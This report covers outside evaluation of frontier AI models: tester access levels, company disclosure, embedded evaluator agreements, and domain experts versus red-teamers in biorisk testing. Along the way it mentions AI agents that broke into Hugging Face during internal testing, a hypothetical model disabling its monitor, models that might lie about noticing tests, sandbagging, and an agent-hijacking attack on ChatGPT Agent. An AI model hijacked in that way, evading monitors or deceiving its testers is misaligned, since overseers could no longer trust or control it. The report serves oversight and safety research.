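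But the successful black-box tools also needed access that ordinary customers don't have. A customer of a chat product can't remove the chat format, make the model write the user's side of the conversation or choose how its reply begins. A company has to give testers those controls, though this doesn't expose activations. The comparison also covered models with narrow, artificial behaviours, and it came out in February 2026, before Anthropic published its work on natural language autoencoders.

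Internal methods also do better on some questions than others. A tester can often reveal a hidden habit with the right prompt, but it is harder to reveal a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. The tester could ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question may lead it to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model could lie.

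An unreliable method can still be useful if testers can check its leads by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Anthropic's researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers left in the original language. An outsider with the same activations could have formed the same suspicion, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

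## Documents, staff and internal systems

Anthropic needed Opus 4.6's training examples to explain why the model replied in Russian. An outsider could not have obtained those examples by querying the model, however many queries they ran. Outsiders also can't use queries to get the results of a company's own tests, or to learn what its staff know about a model but never wrote down.

### What a company's files add

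Charnock and colleagues divide the private information testers could use into four kinds: training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safeguard designs. They grade the disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

Training data affects what a model could have learned. In a minimal disclosure, the company lists the subjects it excluded and the "dual-use" subjects (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) it included. In a substantial one, it also gives the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past its filters. In a comprehensive one, testers can run controlled searches of the data. If a model answers virology questions badly, the filter estimate helps a tester judge whether the model never learned the subject or is failing to show what it knows. Searches can also expose a hidden flaw, as they did for the winning teams in Anthropic's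 hidden-objective game.

Deployment settings include the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before every conversation) and the tools the model can use. A safety rule in the system prompt may make the model refuse a task, and a tester who has read the prompt can tell such a refusal from a lack of ability. Testers also need to know how to run the model well. For METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, its harness for coding agents. Without such a guide, testers might build a weaker harness and underestimate the model.

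Internal test results let outsiders check the company's work. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers report only results with safeguards applied, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Full transcripts would also help a reviewer see whether a low score came from a real limit in the system's abilities or from poor testing.

Documents about safeguards might include a classifier's error rates and the score at which it blocks a request. Testers can then concentrate on the cases where the company's own figures suggest the classifier performs worst. If a safeguard fails on one of 200 subjects and testers have time to try 20, choosing at random gives them a 10% chance of including the faulty one. If the documents narrow the search to 25 subjects that include the faulty one, the chance rises to 80% in the same amount of time. But if the documents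 point to the wrong 25, testers who rely on them entirely will miss the fault, so they should still try some subjects that the company considers safe.

Staff can fill gaps in the documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. An employee might mention a test the team abandoned or a strange result nobody followed up. Interviews also help when there is too much material for researchers to review themselves. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered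 significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### OpenAI's attestation about GPT-5

A company can also tell testers something about its internal results without sharing the results. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own. Charnock and colleagues give this as an example of minimal disclosure.

How much METR could learn from the attestation depends on how good OpenAI's own tests were. If OpenAI answered honestly, and d is the probability that its tests would have revealed a danger that METR had missed, then:

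**odds of danger after the attestation = odds before × (1 − d)**

Suppose the chance of danger was 20% before the attestation. The attestation would lower it to about 2.4% if OpenAI's tests had a d of 0.9, but only to about 18% if they had a d of 0.1. OpenAI could truthfully give the same attestation in either case, or even if it had never run a relevant test.

To tell these cases apart, METR would need a description of the methods, the number of samples and the confidence intervals, which Charnock and colleagues class as substantial disclosure. The attestation still had some value, because OpenAI would find it hard to explain later if its own results had pointed the other way.

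### What METR learned from fuller access

METR has since seen much more than attestations. Anthropic gave it both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR says in its review that it followed up on Anthropic's arguments and obtained further private evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result, so the exchange changed Anthropic's argument before publication.

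In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review private evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which private evidence METR released. OpenAI updated its questionnaire answers from this exercise for METR's pre-deployment testing of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

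Reading a company's evidence can also reveal its weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the public report only summarised the survey results and also relied on private test suites and internal monitoring.

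METR's next large review, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, made more use of internal data. METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much AI contributed to this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

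Some of this evidence was unavailable to anyone testing a released model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Infobae reports that these models' scores help explain why METR's estimate on a benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, while Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. The difference is small relative to METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have established this without Anthropic's records.

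The interviews and polls gave more mixed evidence. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it did little work entirely on its own. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

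People who follow AI closely disagree about how much the private data revealed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier. On his reading, METR's access mainly confirmed what Anthropic had already said publicly. That confirmation is still useful to anyone who doubted the company.

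### Access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with access to information in three levels. They match each level to a standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable | Proposed match in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | Best practice |
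| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | More innovative methods |

Under the Code, signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time (at least 20 business days for most tests). According to Charnock and colleagues, access can count as appropriate if it follows best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes, but the Code doesn't explain what these mean in practice. They try to fill that gap with their levels, which they "believe" correspond to the Code's standards, though they say the standards may change.

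The match for AL1 is the least convincing. AL1 resembles the access outside testers commonly had when the scheme came out in January 2026, so "best practice" here describes common practice more than good testing. If any of the three standards can count as appropriate, a company could also use this match to justify AL1 for every model, even though Charnock and colleagues recommend it only for low-risk ones. AL1 also leaves out activations and token scores, which Apollo Research notes in-house evaluators can expect under the Code where appropriate. If outside testers are entitled to the same access, AL1 would be insufficient for any test that needs activations or token scores.

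The matches for AL2 and AL3 depend on what companies and researchers are doing at the time. Anthropic's arrangement with METR in October 2026 gave outsiders far more information than was usual in January. If other companies do the same, disclosure that Charnock and colleagues treated as innovative could become the state of the art within a year of their paper.

Apollo Research sets a different standard, under which outside evaluators get the same access as the company's employees. If Anthropic's staff began to test models with a new way of reading activations, outsiders would get it too, and nobody would have to revise a list. However, equal access is harder to verify, because an outsider has to know what employees can see. It also depends on which employees the company uses for comparison. A small risk team may see much less than the researchers who train the model. If the company's own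 testers have poor access, outsiders given the same access will too.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published in October 2026, makes a more detailed proposal. According to Mother Jones, METR wants experiments on unreleased models to come with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. This could include training code and the company's simulation tools. Because the standard depends on the question under study, it is easier to apply than a promise of the same access as "employees" in general.

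### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic announced its first full arrangement of this kind on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

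METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. An evaluator that wants to move to a higher tier may hesitate to publish harsh criticism, and in the first tier it would need Anthropic's approval to publish it.

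Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its status, because bank inspectors represent a public authority with legal powers, while METR is a nonprofit that Anthropic chose.

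### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro, assessors may get access to checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to staff, depending on the assessment.

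The agreements differ a good deal, as the terms collected by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and by the assessors themselves make clear:

| Assessor | Question | Main access | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Two reports, after redactions |
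| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its own checks missed? | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's internal alignment tests? | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | A report on released models only, after redactions |
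| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal during training? | Researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

These assessments mostly concern training and internal use, so they could find problems long before a model is ready for release. OpenAI also intends to have METR do a second assessment, covering its monitoring, but as of November they had only a preliminary agreement.

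Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms of access. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, with access to raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can run some of their own tests and read the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more access at any time, although OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

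OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

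Apollo's agreement has tighter rules about staff. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to, and if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of something an employee has admitted when no document confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

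None of the assessors could have reported much by the end of 2026. Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment after that. Apollo's four months will end even later.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics said almost immediately that these agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He knew OpenAI's work with evaluators well, but he also had reason to be hostile, because the company had fired him and two other safety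 employees before the announcement. Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was also critical.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance and can request statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging important safety claims.

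The critics are right that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its access, writes that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's reply doesn't dispute this and is mostly about how the programme will develop. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September, which calls for independent assessments. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met that commitment, but not Altman's earlier, stronger one.

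Narrower access may not make every assessment shallower. Transluce can judge a set of alignment tests without reading Slack if it can see the tests and enough transcripts. Slack would matter more for problems that nobody has thought to include in the scope. For example, an assessor with employee-like access might come across an engineer's offhand complaint that a model keeps disabling a monitor, but under the November terms the assessor would probably have to know what to ask for.

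METR's agreement with OpenAI shows the same trade-off. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR may examine that run thoroughly and still learn little about a failure that arose in another.

### What evaluators may publish

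Publication rights don't change what evaluators find, but they change how much the public can learn from a clean report. If b is the chance that a company blocks a finding without readers learning that anything is missing, then:

**depth for readers = depth for the evaluator × (1 − b)**

Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of detecting a danger that exists, and the company would secretly block half of all dangerous findings. Readers of the public report then have only a 45% chance of learning about the danger. If the chance of danger was 20% before testing, it is still about 12% after a clean public report, compared with 2.4% for someone who sees the full findings and finds them clean. If the evaluator can say that something important is missing, the share of dangerous findings blocked secretly falls, even if the redacted passage stays secret.

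In 2026, the terms on what evaluators could publish varied widely. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot review of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of findings, the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. METR and Redwood researchers could be more open about the Hugging Face investigation, for which they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

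Companies and evaluators argued over these terms in private that autumn. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

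Anthropic and OpenAI later announced better terms than those of the summer pilot. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question redactions without revealing the missing text. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. The public may not learn of a danger that Transluce finds in such a model, although the board committee will.

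An evaluator can also be free to publish its conclusions but not the evidence for them. METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the November report on the speed of AI development. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. METR also acknowledged that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

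Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and would have shown other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was studying. That argument applies to details of method, but it is much weaker for results that reveal a danger without revealing how the company trains its models.

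### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. An evaluator might take secrets to a competitor or store dangerous test transcripts carelessly. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who reviews several companies could pass on know-how without meaning to. According to Reuters, companies have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators and barring those evaluators from working at two companies at once.

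Attackers can also target evaluators. A list of updates from METR mentions two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information either time. But a small nonprofit that keeps several companies' secrets on its own computers would be an attractive target, and it is unlikely to have the security budget of a large AI company.

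Much of this risk disappears if the secrets never leave the company. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed on OpenAI's premises. They could still study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

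Testers who need the model more than the files can use a controlled interface like those used for fine-tuning, which can also let them run tests on activations. For documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access only to what each task requires, logs of every file an evaluator opens, on-site reading rooms, and escorts. More advanced methods use cryptography or secure hardware to let testers check something without seeing the underlying secret, but these are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

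Some of these controls weaken the test itself. An employee may not admit to a problem while a company minder is in the room, which is probably why METR asked for private interviews. Barring evaluators from working for two companies at once protects secrets, but few people do this work, and those who have seen several companies' systems are more likely to notice when one company is doing something unusual.

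Escorts and locked-down laptops can't stop evaluators from remembering what they learn. Confidentiality agreements help, and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor would help more, though it would make recruitment harder. Companies already accept the same risk when they hire researchers, who may later leave for a rival.

The demand on the company's staff is a more practical constraint. They have to prepare documents, approve access, answer questions and review drafts, often while they are also preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that each assessment doesn't begin with a new negotiation. OpenAI's four agreements, by contrast, each had different conditions.

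## Domain experts and generalist red-teamers

Two testers with identical access to a model may find different things, because they ask different questions and judge the replies differently. A domain expert specializes in a field relevant to the harm being tested for, such as virology or network security. A generalist red-teamer is skilled at making AI systems misbehave across many subjects but lacks specialist knowledge of any one harm.

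### What each kind of tester contributes

A domain expert knows how someone could realistically cause harm in the field and which steps usually stop people who try. The expert can ask the model about those steps and judge whether its answers would work. Experts can also use this knowledge to check other people's tests. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test of pathogen knowledge, which might measure the ability to create a weapon or only general microbiology.

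Generalists contribute breadth and skill at provoking failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early project in which crowdworkers attacked an AI assistant. One successful method was to ask the model to play a malevolent character, which takes no knowledge of chemistry or hacking. But some workers produced attacks that only a specialist could evaluate, and the researchers weren't sure the workers had that expertise.

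In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls this "expert red teaming" and acknowledges that the choice of experts influenced how the group probed the model and interpreted its risks. OpenAI now separates subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks and rate the model's help, from red-teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards. Specialists and red-teamers may rarely work together in research. None of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming language models.

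A simple formula shows why collaboration could matter. To find a dangerous ability by questioning a model, a tester has to succeed at three things:

**d = q × e × r**

Here q is the probability that the tester asks about a route to harm that would work, e that they get a full answer, and r that they recognise the answer as dangerous. Suppose q, e and r are 80%, 40% and 90% for a domain expert, and 30%, 90% and 40% for a generalist. Then d is about 29% for the expert alone and 11% for the generalist alone. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them finds the danger about 37% of the time. If the expert chooses the questions and judges the answers while the generalist does the prompting, d rises to about 65%.

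These invented numbers also show how access can replace a skill. If the company gives the expert a helpful-only model and e rises to 95%, the expert reaches 68% without a generalist. That works for capability tests but not for safeguard tests, where the refusals are part of what testers examine.

### A harmless example

Suppose a company fears that its model could teach a beginner to temper chocolate, which means heating and cooling it so that it sets hard and glossy. A generalist and a chocolatier both read two of the model's replies to find out whether it could.

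In one reply, the model writes a confident eight-step procedure. It explains that cocoa butter can form several kinds of crystal and that only one gives a good finish. It tells the beginner to melt dark chocolate at 50°C, cool it to 27°C and warm it to 40°C before pouring it into moulds. The generalist sees plausible theory, exact temperatures and no refusal, and reports a dangerous capability. This is a false alarm. The chocolatier can tell that the procedure fails, because the desired crystals melt at about 34°C and the final warming to 40°C destroys them.

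The other reply contains a refusal to help with tempering, but also a remark that people without a thermometer often stir some chopped, finished chocolate into the melted batch as it cools. The generalist records a refusal, while the chocolatier recognises most of a working method, because finished chocolate already contains the right crystals and the rest of the batch can set around them.

A company that relied on the generalist's report would repeat both mistakes, training the model to withhold the useless procedure while leaving the useful hint in place.

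A careful generalist could look up the correct temperatures in a book on candy making. Relevant facts are harder to look up in a dangerous field, where they may be secret or known mainly to people who have done the work. Specialists call the second kind tacit knowledge.

### The ChatGPT Agent test

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, including websites where the user is logged in. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in it, using a team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities. CAISI initially thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them, though CyberScoop attributes this judgement to OpenAI's engineers.

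The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to control an agent by tampering with the material it reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

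A tester with only conventional security skills might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, while a specialist in agent hijacking might never have found them. The case is good evidence that combined expertise can reveal a danger that either skill alone would probably miss. But no other team attempted the same test, so nobody knows how much of the result came from the mix of skills.

Time may have mattered too. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but red-teamed the released product. The flaws had apparently reached customers by the time anyone understood them, and the same team might have caught them earlier with a longer testing window.

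The UK institute used a similar mix of AI red-teamers and biosecurity specialists to test OpenAI's biological safeguards between May and August 2025. The team searched for universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Red-teamers are better placed to find a way past the safeguards, and biosecurity specialists are better placed to judge whether the model's answers are harmful. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

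OpenAI also gave the UK team helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and its monitoring models' chains of thought, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two organisations met about once a week. OpenAI says that attackers without this access and the team's skill would have found some of the failures much harder to discover.

### SecureBio's work with experts

In SecureBio's April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, three staff members with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning two checkpoints. The model gave them a plan for a series of experiments that largely matched a real but unpublished study. The model is unlikely to have memorised the study, and only someone who knew about it could have noticed the match.

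The experts also caught the model misinterpreting a scientific paper. It kept defending its false conclusion until someone pointed out the error. A generalist who asked the model to check its own answer would probably have been more convinced by the false conclusion.

Some of the model's refusals resembled the second reply about chocolate. In one automated planning task, the model included a refusal in every run but often then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original task's criteria. It therefore scored above zero, even though a grader who counted refusals would have recorded no attempts. SecureBio found the same pattern in conversation, where some of the model's safer replies still contained information that could be misused.

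SecureBio received a version of the model that still had its refusal training, and its experts' knowledge did not make up for this. Two of the three experts had trouble finding the limits of the model's knowledge in their own specialities because it kept refusing to answer, though it answered well on less sensitive subjects. SecureBio also did not test systematically for jailbreaks, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a determined user. A generalist red-teamer could have helped with both problems.

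Two months later, SecureBio's experts manually assessed a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which let them report more directly on its abilities. SecureBio concluded that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, but that the experts still had to contribute because the model's judgement was limited.

In its work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, SecureBio applied its expertise to the company's argument instead of its model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. To check this, a reviewer has to know what the scarce experts do and which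 parts of their work a model could take over.

SecureBio's review is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, but outsiders have cited it as an example to follow. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of a later Anthropic assessment of chemical and biological risk, recommends giving an outside assessor all the non-public data behind such an assessment and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor could then publish a conclusion about the risk. Experts can find weak reasoning this way, but not an ability that nobody tested for.

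### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experts can also put their knowledge into a benchmark that people without that knowledge can run. SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory work, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. They concern methods with dual-use potential but leave out overtly hazardous material.

Anthropic notes that the human baseline comes from scientists who answered questions within their own speciality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that don't require images. The score may be low partly because test-takers must select every correct answer on SecureBio's multiple-response tests.

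GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's Codex harness. These scores aren't directly comparable with 21.1%, because the full test includes images. But SecureBio also compared each model with the individual experts, and both outscored every expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the first model to do so.

Companies can easily rerun the VCT's expert questions on every new checkpoint, and they rely heavily on tests of this kind. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

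However, a fixed question set doesn't let testers follow up on a strange answer, and it doesn't cover threats its writers didn't consider. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. SecureBio leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *2025 in Review*, saying it remains an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

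### What a trial with novices measures

Researchers can investigate that question by giving beginners a model and measuring whether it helps them do better in a laboratory. The beginners are subjects of the trial rather than testers, because they don't look for flaws in the model or judge its answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked individually for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks modelled the steps needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models' safety classifiers were turned off.

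Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 (6.6%) who had only the internet. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

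With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The similar completion rates are therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though the pooled estimate makes a very large average effect unlikely.

An expert's probing and a novice trial can give opposite impressions of the same model without either being wrong:

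| Who takes part | What the work measures | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Whether the model has correct, useful knowledge for someone who knows what to ask | Whether a novice could get that knowledge and use it |
| Generalist red-teamer | Whether someone can provoke a failure or get past the safeguards | Whether the resulting answer would work |
| Novices in a trial | How much the model helps people like them, on average | What a trained scientist or a well-equipped team could do |

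Suppose a model answers 80% of an expert's questions correctly. A novice who thinks of the right question half the time and carries out a correct answer properly a third of the time would complete about 13% of the steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise wrong answers. In the trial, models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better.

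The results are more striking when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

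Experts can also misjudge what beginners will achieve. Before the laboratory results were known, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted in a survey that 27.0% of the AI group and 12.0% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and expected a large benefit from AI that did not appear. This weakens the part of OpenAI's expert probing in which specialists rated how much a model would help a novice. The specialists' ratings of how much it would help someone like themselves are probably more reliable.

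A trial with novices can't settle how trained people might misuse a model. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic published a threat report in September 2026 with several case studies of scientific researchers who used its models to develop biological weapons. An expert's own experience with the model is much more informative about such users than the average result for beginners. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and tools have kept improving.

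### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given domain experts and generalist red-teamers the same model, access and time and compared their findings. The evidence that expertise deepens a test comes from individual cases and from reasoning about what each group knows. That evidence is plausible but can't show how many dangers a generalist team would miss.

Researchers could test this much as the UK institute tested methods for finding sandbagging. They could plant known flaws in a model, using harmless subjects such as chocolate-making, and assign teams at random. Some teams would contain only experts, some only generalists, and some a mixture. The researchers would count the flaws each team found and its false alarms.

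If experts and generalists working separately found 37% of the flaws between them and mixed teams found 65%, as in the invented example, researchers running such a study would need about 45 unrelated flaws per arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat some tests with a helpful-only model, because the generalists' advantage might shrink if the model didn't refuse requests.

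### Few experts, and models that outscore them

Expert testing is hard to expand. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed for novel chemical or biological weapons. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that it probably could not, but criticises how much the decision depended on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one unexamined speciality could leave a serious gap.

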